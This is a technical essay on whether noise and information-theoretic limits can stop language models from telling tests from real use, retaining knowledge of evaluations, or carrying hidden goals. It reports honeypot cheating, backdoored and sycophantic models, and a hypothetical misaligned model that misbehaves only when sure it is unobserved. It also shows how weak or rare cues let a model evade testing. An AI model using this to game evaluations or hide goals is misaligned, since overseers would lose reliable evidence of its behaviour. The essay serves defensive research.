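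Mitchell and colleagues found the largest gap between proved and measured leakage. They trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on emails with very little noise, only 1/256 of the clipping length at each step. The proved μ was about 13,000, or about 572 if each email entered training five times, and both values are too high to guarantee any protection. Yet every older type of canary gave a measured μ below 1.35, which corresponds to guessing with at most 75 percent accuracy. Only their new canaries, which a language model wrote with extra randomness, exceeded 1.35.

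The low measurements don't show that the true μ was close to 1. With 3,000 included and 3,000 excluded canaries, even perfect guessing would have produced an estimate of only 7.17, so the audits could not have confirmed a value of 572. A better attack also found a leak that audits with the older canaries had missed.

Audits are more decisive when they contradict a proof, because a valid result above the proved limit means there is a mistake in the mathematics or the code. In the 4,096-number example with noise of 2,550, no reader should be right more than 51 percent of the time. If a probe were right 55 percent of the time on 10,000 fresh vectors, chance would be very unlikely to explain it, and the developers should look for a reused random seed or a path that lets information bypass the noise.

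## Can noise stop a model from telling a test from real use?

Before Anthropic releases a model, it runs the model through simulated situations and reviews the transcripts for bad behaviour. In 43 percent of these transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test, and this affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes this figure from the model's system card, a developer's report on a new model. The figure was 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

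To produce these figures, an investigator examines each transcript with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activations. A judge model then gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the recognition to something concrete the model chose or did.

As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of how much this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43 percent also doesn't measure how well the model can tell tests from real use, because that also depends on how often it suspects a test in real use. If it suspected a test in 43 percent of real conversations, its suspicion would carry no information about the setting. If it suspected one in only 3 percent of real conversations, a guess based on its suspicion would be right 70 percent of the time.

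Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated its awareness of an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, according to Forkast. An earlier GPT-5.5 checkpoint did so in 43 percent. Anthropic's figure is also 43 percent but measures something different. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or only mentioned them less often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

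A small experiment suggests that recognising a test can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task that tempts a model to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and tested the line in one honeypot, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

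OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a different pattern in agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. It compared six models' decisions in tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, and a correct purpose had the opposite effect from a wrong one. The gaps between tests and real use were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose themselves.

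The two findings may be compatible, because the line in the honeypot also hinted at a purpose, which was to measure the agent's behaviour.

### From information to behaviour

In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) derives a limit on how differently a model can behave in tests and in real use. Let S be the setting, Z everything the model receives during the interaction, and A its action. If every action has a loss between 0 and B, the expected losses in the two settings differ by at most

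B · √(2 · I(S; Z))

with the information in nats.

To see why, let TV be the total variation distance between the action distributions in the two settings. The expected losses can differ by at most B · TV. Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and let M be the even mixture of the two action distributions. Each distribution is TV/2 from M in total variation, so by Pinsker's inequality its Kullback–Leibler divergence from M is at least 2 · (TV/2)², or TV²/2. The average of the two divergences is I(S; A), so TV is at most √(2 · I(S; A)). The data-processing inequality completes the proof, since the action can't carry more information about the setting than the input does.

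The honeypot result can be used to check the formula. If half the runs include the extra line, knowing whether Fable 5.2 cheated in a run provides about 0.06 nats of information about whether the line was there. With cheating counted as a loss of 1, the formula then limits the gap in cheating rates between runs with and without the line to at most 35 percentage points. The measured gap was 27 points, which is within this limit.

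A small amount of information is enough to change behaviour a lot. To keep the gap below 5 percent of B, I(S; Z) must be at most 0.00125 nats, or 0.0018 bits. At 0.5 nats or more, the formula gives no useful limit, because the gap can never exceed B. A fair one-bit secret contains 0.69 nats, so the limit becomes useless well before the model can be certain of the setting.

The factor of 2 is right only if tests and real use are equally common, a condition missing from the statement of the theorem. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are tests and the model recognises every one. The information is then only 0.056 nats, and the formula gives a maximum gap of 33 percent of B, but the true gap can be all of B. If a fraction p of inputs are tests, the valid limit is

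B · √(I(S; Z) / (2p(1 − p)))

When p is 1 percent, keeping the gap below 5 percent means limiting the information to about 1/25 of what is allowed when p is one half. Developers can avoid this problem by calculating the information as if tests and real use were equally common. A capacity limit already covers that case because it holds for every input distribution.

The loss also has to be the same function of the action in both settings. Santos-Grueiro allows it to depend on the setting, and the theorem then fails. For example, deleting a database might have a loss of 0 in a test and B in real use. A model that always deletes the database behaves identically in both settings, so its actions carry no information about S, yet the gap is B.

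Finally, the formula uses all the information in the full input about whether it is a test. For many current tests, this is probably close to the maximum, because they differ from real use in length, style, tools and subject. Noise inside the model lowers this figure only if it covers a cut, because I(S; Z) can then refer to the noisy signal instead of the prompt.

### What testing alone cannot settle

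If a model can recognise every test, no amount of testing can establish how it will behave in real use. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a result of this kind. The argument pairs any well-behaved model with a hypothetical second one that copies it whenever it detects a test and does something else otherwise. Both give the same distribution of test results, so evaluators who see only behaviour during tests can't tell them apart. The result assumes that models are able to follow such a conditional policy.

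As evidence, the paper describes a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, with this type of policy. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model complied perfectly when the prompt contained an explicit sign of a test, but its behaviour diverged when the prompt conveyed the same intent only implicitly.

Limiting a model's information about its setting would restore some of the value of testing. Suppose developers could prove that TV is at most 0.05. The model's rates of misbehavior in tests and in real use could then differ by at most 5 percentage points. A model that misbehaved in 30 percent of real uses would have to misbehave in at least 25 percent of tests, but one that misbehaved in 1 percent of real uses could still pass every test.

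Differential privacy works better for rare failures because it limits the ratio of two probabilities as well as their difference. In the 4,096-number example, suppose the whole decision passes through one vector with noise of 2,550, so that ε is about 0.16 at a δ of 0.00001. If a model misbehaves in 0.1 percent of real uses, it must misbehave in at least 0.084 percent of tests. About 3,600 tests would have a 95 percent chance of catching the misbehavior.

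### Training a model to ignore the setting

Santos-Grueiro also tested a method that tries to hide the setting without adding noise. Regime-blind fine-tuning trains a model and a probe against each other. The probe learns to predict the setting from one of the model's internal vectors, while the model learns to do its task and make the probe fail. The model minimises

L_task − λ · L_probe

where L_task is the model's error on the task, L_probe is the probe's error in predicting the setting, and λ controls the pressure to hide it. The probe is a two-layer network with a width of 512. It reads the last token's vector after the final transformer layer.

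Santos-Grueiro tried this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three artificial cases. In each, a cue in the prompt stands in for the setting and triggers a failure:

- **Sycophancy:** the model agrees with a false claim if the user is a flat-earther, but not if the user is a scientist.
- **Backdoor:** the model writes insecure code if the prompt gives a particular year.
- **Data leak:** the model reveals a memorised secret if the prompt says that debug mode is on.

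The pressure rose gradually during training, with these results:

| Case | Model | Did the failure stop? | Did the probe fall to chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Qwen | yes, at a pressure near 1.0 | yes, from about 0.5 |
| Sycophancy | Llama | yes, near 0.375, but it returned | only at much higher pressure |
| Backdoor | Qwen | no | no |
| Backdoor | Llama | yes, from 0.56 to 0.75, but it returned | no |
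| Data leak | Qwen | yes, near 0.83 | yes, at the same point |
| Data leak | Llama | yes, from 0.44 to 0.63, then it returned and stopped again | no |

Qwen's data leak is the only case where the probe fails and the behaviour stops at the same point, which is what the method aims for. In Qwen's sycophancy case, the probe was near chance while the model still agreed with the flat-earther. If the model was still giving the scientist the right answer, as its stable task score suggests, its output depended on who was asking. Everything a transformer writes passes through its final layer, so that layer must have carried this information at some token. Either the probe was too weak to find this information, or it appeared at a token the probe didn't read.

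The backdoored Llama model had the opposite problem. According to the paper's text and tables, it stopped writing insecure code while the probe could still read the year, although one figure caption puts the probe's accuracy near chance. The model therefore still had the information it needed to misbehave, and it wrote insecure code again at higher pressure.

The evidence is thin even for the successful cases. Each behaviour score comes from one fixed prompt with no random sampling, and each cue is a short explicit phrase. Santos-Grueiro's protocol also includes retraining the models at fixed pressures, to check that the changes did not depend on increasing the pressure gradually. But the representative pressure listed for Qwen's sycophancy is 0.06, and during the gradual increase the failure stopped only near 1.0.

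Regime-blind fine-tuning can't guarantee secrecy, because a failed probe doesn't show the information is gone. The model might encode the setting in a form the probe can't read, or make the probe consistently wrong, which still reveals the setting to a reader that reverses the probe's answers. Santos-Grueiro claims only that the method makes the setting harder to use, and explicitly does not claim protection against every reader.

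The choice of the final layer is also questionable. A comparison of 35 models found the signal of test recognition strongest near the middle of the network, so a probe at the end may miss recognition that is easy to read earlier. Later tokens can also use the middle layers' results through the cache, even if those results can't be read from a single token's final vector. A probe near the middle would probably give a stronger audit.

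### Where the noise could go

Adding noise at the input is the simplest way to cover a cut, because everything the model computes then starts from a noisy copy. If the system blanks out tokens at random and a single token reveals the test, the behaviour gap can be as large as the fraction of tokens that survive. Limiting the gap to 5 percent therefore means keeping only one token in 20. If any of 50 tokens would reveal the test, the system can keep only about one in 1,000, too few for any model to do useful work. The system would also have to add the same noise to everything that arrives later, including files, web pages and tool results.

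The system could instead add noise to one layer's vectors. In the 4,096-number example, limiting the gap to 5 percent requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1,020, which is less than the noise needed to limit accuracy at guessing the setting to 51 percent. (Using Santos-Grueiro's formula and Shannon's capacity instead of the exact calculation raises the 1,020 to 1,280.) With a standard deviation of 1,020, one vector can carry at most 0.003 bits about anything. But a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives the later layers 1,000 vectors, so the noise would have to be about 32 times stronger to keep the same limit for all the vectors combined.

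The limit doesn't depend on which layer receives the noise, since the proof uses only the clip and the noise level. Layers below the noise will still carry information that separates tests from real use, but no more of it can reach the layers above than the limit allows, provided that no path bypasses the noise.

A third possibility is to add noise after the final layer at every step. This limits only what reaches the text, so the model can still recognize the test and its cache is unaffected. Any information that passes from the prompt to the model's actions must go through the noise, because the model produces every token from a noisy final vector. But each token leaks more information about the setting, so noise strong enough to hide the setting over a whole paragraph would make the text unreadable, as with DP-Prompt.

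#### Hiding the setting without hiding the task

Noise this strong also hides the task, which may differ between tests and real use. Suppose 30 percent of tests and 1 percent of real requests involve hacking. A model that refuses every hacking request and accepts everything else will refuse 29 percentage points more often in tests, even if it has no concept of a test. Noise can't reduce that gap to 5 points unless it often makes the model get the topic wrong. Developers could remove the gap by giving tests the same mix of topics as real use.

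Weaker noise fitted to a known cue is of little use here, because anyone who has identified a cue, such as the honeypot's line about a benchmark, can delete it. The difficult cues are the ones nobody has found.

Hsu and Arnesen's results make it even harder to choose which secret to hide. If a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks a test is for, hiding only whether it is being tested may have little effect. Noise that makes every pair of inputs look alike would also hide the purpose, but the task itself often reveals it. For example, a test of whether an agent obeys a warning has to contain a warning that the agent can read.

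A model may also think about oversight without deciding whether it is in a test or in real use. Apollo Research calls this metagaming and gives the example of a model that follows a user's instructions because a monitor might catch it if it doesn't. Such a model could reason the same way in both settings, so hiding which one it is in would not stop this reasoning.

#### The noise must be the same everywhere

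Developers might want to add noise only during tests, so that customers don't get worse answers. A model could then recognize a test by its noise. Even a small difference in noise strength is easy to detect, because a wide vector contains thousands of samples of the noise. Suppose the standard deviation is 2,550 in tests and 2,500 in real use. A reader can square the vector's 4,096 noisy numbers and add them up. That total typically varies by about 2.2 percent at random, but it differs by about 4 percent between the two settings, so the reader can identify the setting with 81 percent accuracy. The proof for a standard deviation of 2,550 limits accuracy to 51 percent, but it assumes the same noise level in tests and real use.

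Customers would therefore have to accept the full loss of performance from the noise. The clip, the random number generator and the stopping rule would also have to be the same in testing and real use.

#### Weak cues add up

Removing the obvious cues may not help much if many faint ones remain. Suppose an agent's task has 100 independent details, such as file names and dates, and a guess between test and real use based on any one of them is right 55 percent of the time. A majority vote of all 100 is right about 84 percent of the time. Each detail carries only 0.005 nats of information, but together they can carry up to 0.5 nats, the point at which Santos-Grueiro's limit becomes useless. In a long task, each file the agent opens adds more such details.

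### Making tests look like real use

More realistic tests reduce the information in the input itself. They need no cut and don't make the model less useful to customers.

In June 2026 OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a method that has a new model continue the beginnings of real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that models recognise these tests about as often as they suspect a test in real use, which is not true of traditional tests. OpenAI checked the method's predictions by registering forecasts in advance for how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. For behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than the previous model's real-world rates in 8 of 11 comparisons, and more accurately predicted behaviour than a set of deliberately challenging prompts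 in all 4 comparisons.

Equal rates of suspicion in tests and real use don't prove that the inputs are indistinguishable, because the model may act on other differences. A proof is possible in one special case. Suppose a new model is already in use, and after each message arrives, a random draw hidden from the model decides whether its reply goes to the user or only to the evaluators. The message has the same distribution either way, so I(S; Z) is exactly zero for that reply, even without noise.

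That guarantee ends with the first reply. If evaluators continue the conversation, they must simulate the user or the tools, and the simulation may contain new cues. Testing a model before release also means replaying conversations whose replies come from an older model, and the new model might detect that it didn't write them.

Replaying real conversations also works only for behaviour that is common enough to appear in them. A developer who wants to know how a model would respond to a rare chance to do serious harm usually has to invent the situation. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get real conversations, which are private.

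Invented tests can become more realistic too. Ivanov reports in a forum comment that a set of alignment tests called LURE was indistinguishable from real-use data. According to Santos-Grueiro, others use a probe to guide the rewriting of benchmark prompts until they look more like real use. As in regime-blind fine-tuning, the prompts may still contain cues that the probe misses but the model can detect. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests keeping facts about tests out of training data, which would leave the cues in place but could make them harder for the model to interpret.

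Real use can also be made to resemble safety tests, as Brazilek and Ornament (2026) propose in *Plan B for Alignment*, so that a model can never be sure its actions are unobserved. If a fraction q of real sessions looked exactly like tests, TV would be at most 1 − q. With q at 90 percent, a model could still recognise one real session in ten.

The undated essay *Deployment Awareness* explains why even rarer recognition could matter. Suppose that only 1 percent of the time, a misaligned model becomes highly confident that it is in real use, perhaps because the context is too rich to fake. If it understands that developers will test it before they deploy it, it can plan to misbehave only in those cases and behave well in all others, so no test would reveal the plan.

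An average measure can be small even when a rare cue gives away real use. If real use produces a unique cue in 1 percent of conversations and is otherwise identical to a test, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.01, and a conversation carries on average only 0.0035 nats of information about whether it is a test. But in a million real conversations, the model would have about 10,000 opportunities to act while nearly certain that it was not being tested.

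Adding noise would keep a model from telling a test from real use better than making tests realistic would. In the 4,096-number example with noise of 2,550, the chance that one noisy vector at least doubles the reader's odds of being in real use is below 1 in 10⁴⁰, however rich the original context was. Realistic tests can't give such an assurance, because evaluators can't copy a cue they don't know about.

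## Can noise limit what a model keeps in its weights?

A cue that gives away a test is useful only to a model that knows something about tests. Models learn much of this in training, from papers, forum posts and published transcripts, and store it in their weights. If developers add noise during training, they can prove a limit on how much any one piece of training data affects the weights.

### Private training, step by step

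DP-SGD, the private training method mentioned earlier, clips each example's gradient, gᵢ, to a maximum length C and adds noise to the total for each random batch. The noise has a standard deviation of σC in every coordinate. If the expected batch size is B, the new weights w after one step are

w − (η/B) · (Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise)

where η is the step size. An accountant adds up the privacy loss over all the steps, using the composition rules.

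Because of clipping, even a very unusual example can move the sum by at most C. The noise doesn't depend on the batch size B, so dividing by a larger B shrinks the noise relative to what the examples have in common. Private training therefore works best with very large batches.

The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained entirely with DP-SGD. Training took 100,000 steps, with σ set to 0.614 and about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. At those settings, the noise in the averaged gradient has a total length of about 4 percent of C. With batches of 512 sequences, it would be 38 times C, far larger than the gradient itself.

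The guarantee is an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. An ε of 2 alone would let a reader of the weights guess with 88 percent accuracy whether the training data included a particular sequence. The real protection is much better, because the reader doesn't know which steps used the sequence. The data came to 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence had a chance q of about 0.00004 of entering any given batch. Over n steps, the total variation distance between training with the sequence and training without it is at most about

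½ · q · √(n(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

This comes to 0.023, which limits the reader's accuracy to 51.2 percent.

### One sequence or a hundred

That limit covers the presence of one sequence. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in a single sequence, but can generally provide relevant information that appears in many sequences.

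Under the standard rule for groups, a procedure that is (ε, δ)-private for one record is (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ)-private for k records, so the protection weakens quickly as k grows. The last column of the table instead multiplies the total variation distance by k, which gives a tighter limit.

| Sequences that contain the fact | ε | δ | Limit on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 51.2% |
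| 10 | 20 | 0.53 | 62% |
| 100 | 200 | over 1 | none |

An ε of 200 would allow some outputs to be e²⁰⁰ times as likely with the fact as without it, and a δ above 1 puts no limit on the outputs. The group rule stops giving any guarantee at 11 sequences, and the tighter calculation stops at 43.

A single document can exceed those numbers. Google split long documents into several sequences and sampled some documents up to seven times. The guarantee applies to each piece and each copy separately. A 13,000-token paper about how a company tests its models would fill about 13 sequences, or 91 if it appeared seven times.

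Many papers describe how developers test models, and a model can also infer this information. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. No single distance identifies the city, but the model could then say it was Paris and answer questions about it, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning. Similarly, a model might work out what a honeypot looks like from many documents that never describe one.

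Private training is designed to let a model learn what many examples share, so it doesn't keep widely repeated knowledge out of the weights. It is better suited to secrets that appear in very few examples. If the description of an unpublished test appeared in only one training sequence, VaultGemma's guarantee would cover it.

### What private training costs

Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model sometimes did. VaultGemma also has a proven bound, which a failed extraction can't establish on its own, as the audits showed.

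The model is much less capable than an ordinary one of its size:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The loss is largest on trivia, where many answers probably appear in only a few documents. Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe, so noise may not explain the whole gap. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of text the models wrote. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5 percent, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1 percent for GPT-2.

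VaultGemma was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy when Google released it, and no larger one seems to have appeared since. Sinha and McKenna report that, for a given amount of computation, private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual. Private training is therefore an expensive way to build a frontier model.

### How much fits in the weights

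Even without noise, a model can store only a limited amount of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the limit by training small GPT-style models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculating how many fewer bits it takes to encode the training data with the model's help. The saving stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data they added. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the raw capacity went unused.

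Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, with the low end coming from work on invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2.00 bits per parameter in a small add-on to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78, for random labels in one family of transformers. These figures measure how much a particular training method stored. A better method might store more, and the only hard limit is the raw size of the weights.

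At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model of VaultGemma's size could store 3.6 billion bits, or 0.28 bits per training sequence, so it could keep almost nothing about a typical sequence. Morris and colleagues therefore predict that most modern models have been trained on too much data for anyone to reliably detect whether an average example was included. But a low average doesn't prevent a model from storing a particular sequence. A thousand-word account of how a company tests its models might take 4,000 bits to store, the capacity of about 1,100 parameters out of a billion.

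Morris and colleagues divide what a model stores into two parts. One is generalisation, or knowledge of the process that produces the data. The other is unintended memorisation, which is whatever the model knows about its own dataset X beyond that:

H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

Here Θ is the true process and Θ̂ is the trained model. Private training limits the second part. At VaultGemma's settings, the weights can reveal at most 0.0032 bits about one sequence to someone who knows all the others. If the sequences were independent draws from the process, all 12.7 billion together could add at most 40 million bits of unintended memorisation. This is 0.04 bits per parameter, about a ninetieth of the capacity Morris and colleagues measured. Sequences from split or repeated documents are not independent, so the real limit is looser.

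Private training does not limit generalisation in this way. What tests usually look like is a pattern across many documents, so private training mostly does not stop a model from learning it.

### Adding noise to finished weights

Developers could also add noise to the weights after training. Achille and colleagues use this idea to define how much information the weights hold. They choose a reference distribution P for the weights before seeing the data and a noisy distribution Q around the trained weights, and then minimise

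E_Q[loss] + β · KL(Q ‖ P)

The KL term is the information in the weights, and β sets how much extra loss is acceptable to remove some of it. Suppose P is a bell curve of width 1 around zero and training has set one weight to 1. That weight holds 1.2 bits if it can take noise of 0.5 before the loss rises noticeably, and 10 bits if it can take noise of only 0.001.

The result depends on the choice of P and Q. If nobody adds the noise, it only describes how precisely the weights must be specified for the task. If the developers add the noise and discard the original weights, the average of KL(Q ‖ P) over possible datasets is an upper bound on how much information the noisy weights contain about the training data. This is the variational bound again, with P as the reference.

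That total doesn't show which facts survive the noise. A fact that matters in one prompt in 10,000 hardly affects the average loss, so it counts as almost no information under the definition. The noise might destroy such a fact, but the fact might survive if many weights encode it.

In 2020 Aditya Golatkar, Achille and Soatto used noise of this kind to make image classifiers forget chosen training data, which they called scrubbing. Their method adds most of the noise along directions in which the remaining data hardly constrain the weights. It aims to make the scrubbed weights hard to distinguish from those of a network never trained on the deleted data. By the data-processing inequality, no method of reading the weights could then extract much about that data. The proof requires a smooth loss function, and practical versions rely on approximating how the loss changes near the trained weights.

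### Certified unlearning

Later work turned this aim into a guarantee modelled on differential privacy. After a request to delete a set of records, the probability of any resulting model must match, up to ε and δ, its probability under a procedure that never used those records. Retraining from scratch without the records meets this guarantee exactly but may be too expensive.

Chuan Guo and colleagues published an early unlearning method in 2020 for linear models with a convex loss. It makes one correction to the weights, and random noise added during the original training hides the small error that remains. Langevin unlearning, from 2024, trains the model with noisy gradient steps. To unlearn, it takes more of these steps on the data that remains after the deletion. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) notes that developers using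 this method have to choose the noise level before training. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) points out that such methods are useful only if they need far fewer steps than retraining.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, removed the conditions on the loss. They clip the trained weights to length C₀, then take T noisy steps on the remaining data with step size γ and gradients clipped to length C₁. The noise needs a variance of

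σ² = (9 ln(1/δ) / (ε²T)) · (C₀ + C₁γT)²

One run starts from the original model, and another starts from a model that never saw the deleted records. Clipping keeps the two models at most 2C₀ apart at the start, and each step can push them at most 2C₁γ further apart. The noise at each step hides part of the total distance, as in privacy amplification by iteration, but this method relies on clipping instead of a convex loss. For an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001, adding all the noise in one step would require a standard deviation of 9.7 × C₀ in every weight.

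| Method | What the proof needs | Where researchers have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | convex loss, linear model | linear classifiers, some on top of a fixed network |
| Langevin unlearning | smooth loss with a known constant, noisy training from the start, a well-behaved limiting distribution | mainly logistic regression |
| Koloskova and colleagues | clipping and plain gradient steps during unlearning | whole networks of up to 20,000 parameters, or three new layers on a fixed ResNet-18 |

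Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the training images. On small colour photographs, the 20,000-parameter network reached 50 percent accuracy in 23 passes over the data, compared with 30 for retraining. With the larger fixed network and a hundred classes of image, it took 32 passes to reach 60 percent, compared with 34 for retraining. A version trained with DP-SGD, which had to cover all the deleted images as one group, never exceeded 20 percent accuracy, even with an ε of 50.

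The proof by Koloskova and colleagues assumes nothing about the original weights except their length, so the noise has to hide everything the original training taught, including what the developers wanted to keep. In one run, 30 noisy steps reduced accuracy almost to zero, and ordinary fine-tuning then overtook retraining in about one pass over the data. The researchers suggest that useful information survived the noise. But their proof implies that the noisy steps can pass on less than 0.1 bits about the original weights, so most of the head start probably came from elsewhere, perhaps from what the model learned from the remaining data during those steps.

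Scaling up is hard because every weight receives noise, so the total length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) adds noise to one block of weights at a time, which kept accuracy from collapsing in its image classifiers with the same ε and δ. A language model with billions of parameters is still far larger than any model in the table.

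Even perfect unlearning would leave the model with whatever it could learn from the remaining data. Before using unlearning, developers would also have to list every record that reveals how they test models, and if they could do that before training, they could leave those records out.

### Filtering the training data

Cam's November 2026 proposal to keep facts about tests out of training data also covers specific training environments and oversight mechanisms. An undated essay, *The case for removing alignment and ML research*, had already suggested the blunter approach of dropping whole discussion sites and the main archive of machine-learning papers.

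One motive for limiting what a model keeps in its weights comes from *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), which describes GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoning, unprompted, that what it does in training may shape future models. A misaligned model could reason the same way and behave well until training ends, and would do this better if it knew the details of the training method. Cam says the case for filtering relies heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments, and wants more experiments before making formal recommendations.

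Experiments on other subjects suggest that filtering can work. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* removed documents related to biological weapons before training 6.9-billion-parameter models. A list of blocked terms let about 90 percent of documents through using little compute, and a small classifier reviewed those containing at least two of the terms. The resulting models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge.

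Filtering individual tokens can be more precise than filtering whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that token filtering removed as much of an unwanted ability as document filtering did, while harming other abilities less. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the method became more effective as models grew, over a hundredfold range of scale.

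Filtering training data has had mixed results. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found filtering effective and selective in protein models, but not necessarily durable, because fine-tuning could restore what filtering had removed. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that filtering often works surprisingly poorly at the later stage where a model learns from example answers. In one case, dropping a set of prompts did not stop a model from attempting blackmail in a contrived scenario, but having a different model write the answers to those prompts did.

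Knowledge of tests is probably harder to remove than knowledge of pathogens, because it has fewer distinctive terms and overlaps with ordinary writing about software and research. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning they observed arose during reinforcement learning, when a model practises tasks and training rewards success. Filtering documents would not remove what a model learns from its training environments.

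Filtering training data puts no numerical bound on what a model learns, because it doesn't limit the effect of the sequences it misses. Suppose 100,000 sequences reveal how a company tests its models and a filter removes 99 percent of them. The model still trains on the other 1,000, and one clear explanation among them may be enough for it to learn how the tests work.

Combining the filter with private training could give a numerical bound. If only ten such sequences got through, noise at VaultGemma's level would limit a reader to 62 percent accuracy in guessing whether the training data had contained them. But the filter would have to catch 99.99 percent of such sequences, and the developers would need a reliable count of what it missed. The rest of the data would also have to be free of hints from which the model could infer the same facts. Even then, the model could learn those facts after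 training from a web page or file it opened during a task.

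## Can noise stop a hidden goal from being carried along?

Training can leave a goal in the weights that the developers never intended. Noise in the running model's memory can't keep such a goal out, however strong the noise is. The argument has four steps:

1. The mutual information between two variables is zero unless both can vary.
2. A goal fixed in the weights stays the same at every step while the model is in use.
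3. The model that writes a vector to memory has the same weights as the model that later reads it, so the goal is already present at both ends.
4. The goal therefore doesn't have to pass through the memory, and noise there can't block it.

In symbols, let W be the weights, G the goal they contain and Z the noisy vector. The weights determine the goal, so H(G | W) = 0 and

I(G; Z | W) = 0

at every noise level, including none. Developers could prove a limit of zero bits here without changing the model's behaviour at all.

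Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single fixed object as the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) contrasts this with Shannon's measure, which describes a random source. A fixed goal has some complexity, but the reader already has the goal and needs no description of it.

The third step holds for noise across time but can fail for noise across depth, because the layers above and below the noise have different weights. A goal stored only in the lower layers would have to act through the noise, but training could store it in the upper layers too. The second step fails for goals that a model picks up during use. If a web page gives an agent a new goal halfway through a task, the agent has to carry that goal in memory, and noise can limit it.

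### What a plan has to remember

A bound on working memory limits what changes during a task, such as observations, progress through a plan, or whether some condition has been met. Let A be the next step of a hidden plan and X everything the model can currently see. To determine the next step with certainty, memory has to supply an average of

H(A | X)

bits, with the weights fixed. That number can be large, small or zero.

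Suppose an agent sees a random 128-bit password early in a task and needs it much later, when it can get those bits only from memory. In the 4,096-number example, noise of 54 limits one vector to at most 1 bit. By the bound that Noorbakhsh and colleagues applied to prompts, the agent's chance of recovering the password is then at most 2/128, or 1.6 percent. A tight limit helps, but it has to cover the whole task. If the agent writes 100 such vectors while it can still see the password and reads them all later, the bound rises to 79 percent. If it can save the password in a file, the bound no longer applies.

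A plan that depends on one event, such as the end of monitoring, requires only one bit of memory. With noise of 54, one vector can preserve that bit with 88 percent accuracy. If each step receives only the previous noisy vector, the model has to keep copying the bit, and after ten copies the accuracy is at most 53 percent. But the same noise leaves at most 1 bit per step for the legitimate task. With noise of 10, each vector could carry 29 bits, but the plan's one bit could then be recovered with 99 percent accuracy even after more than 100 million copies.

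Some hidden goals need no memory. A model might insert a security flaw whenever someone asks it for login code. Each request contains all the information the model needs to do this, so it could continue even if the developers erased its memory after every request. Longer plans can work this way too, if the model can tell from a half-finished file which step comes next. To stop such goals, noise would have to hide the relevant part of the current input, which is as hard as hiding the signs of a test.

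### Goals that differ between agents

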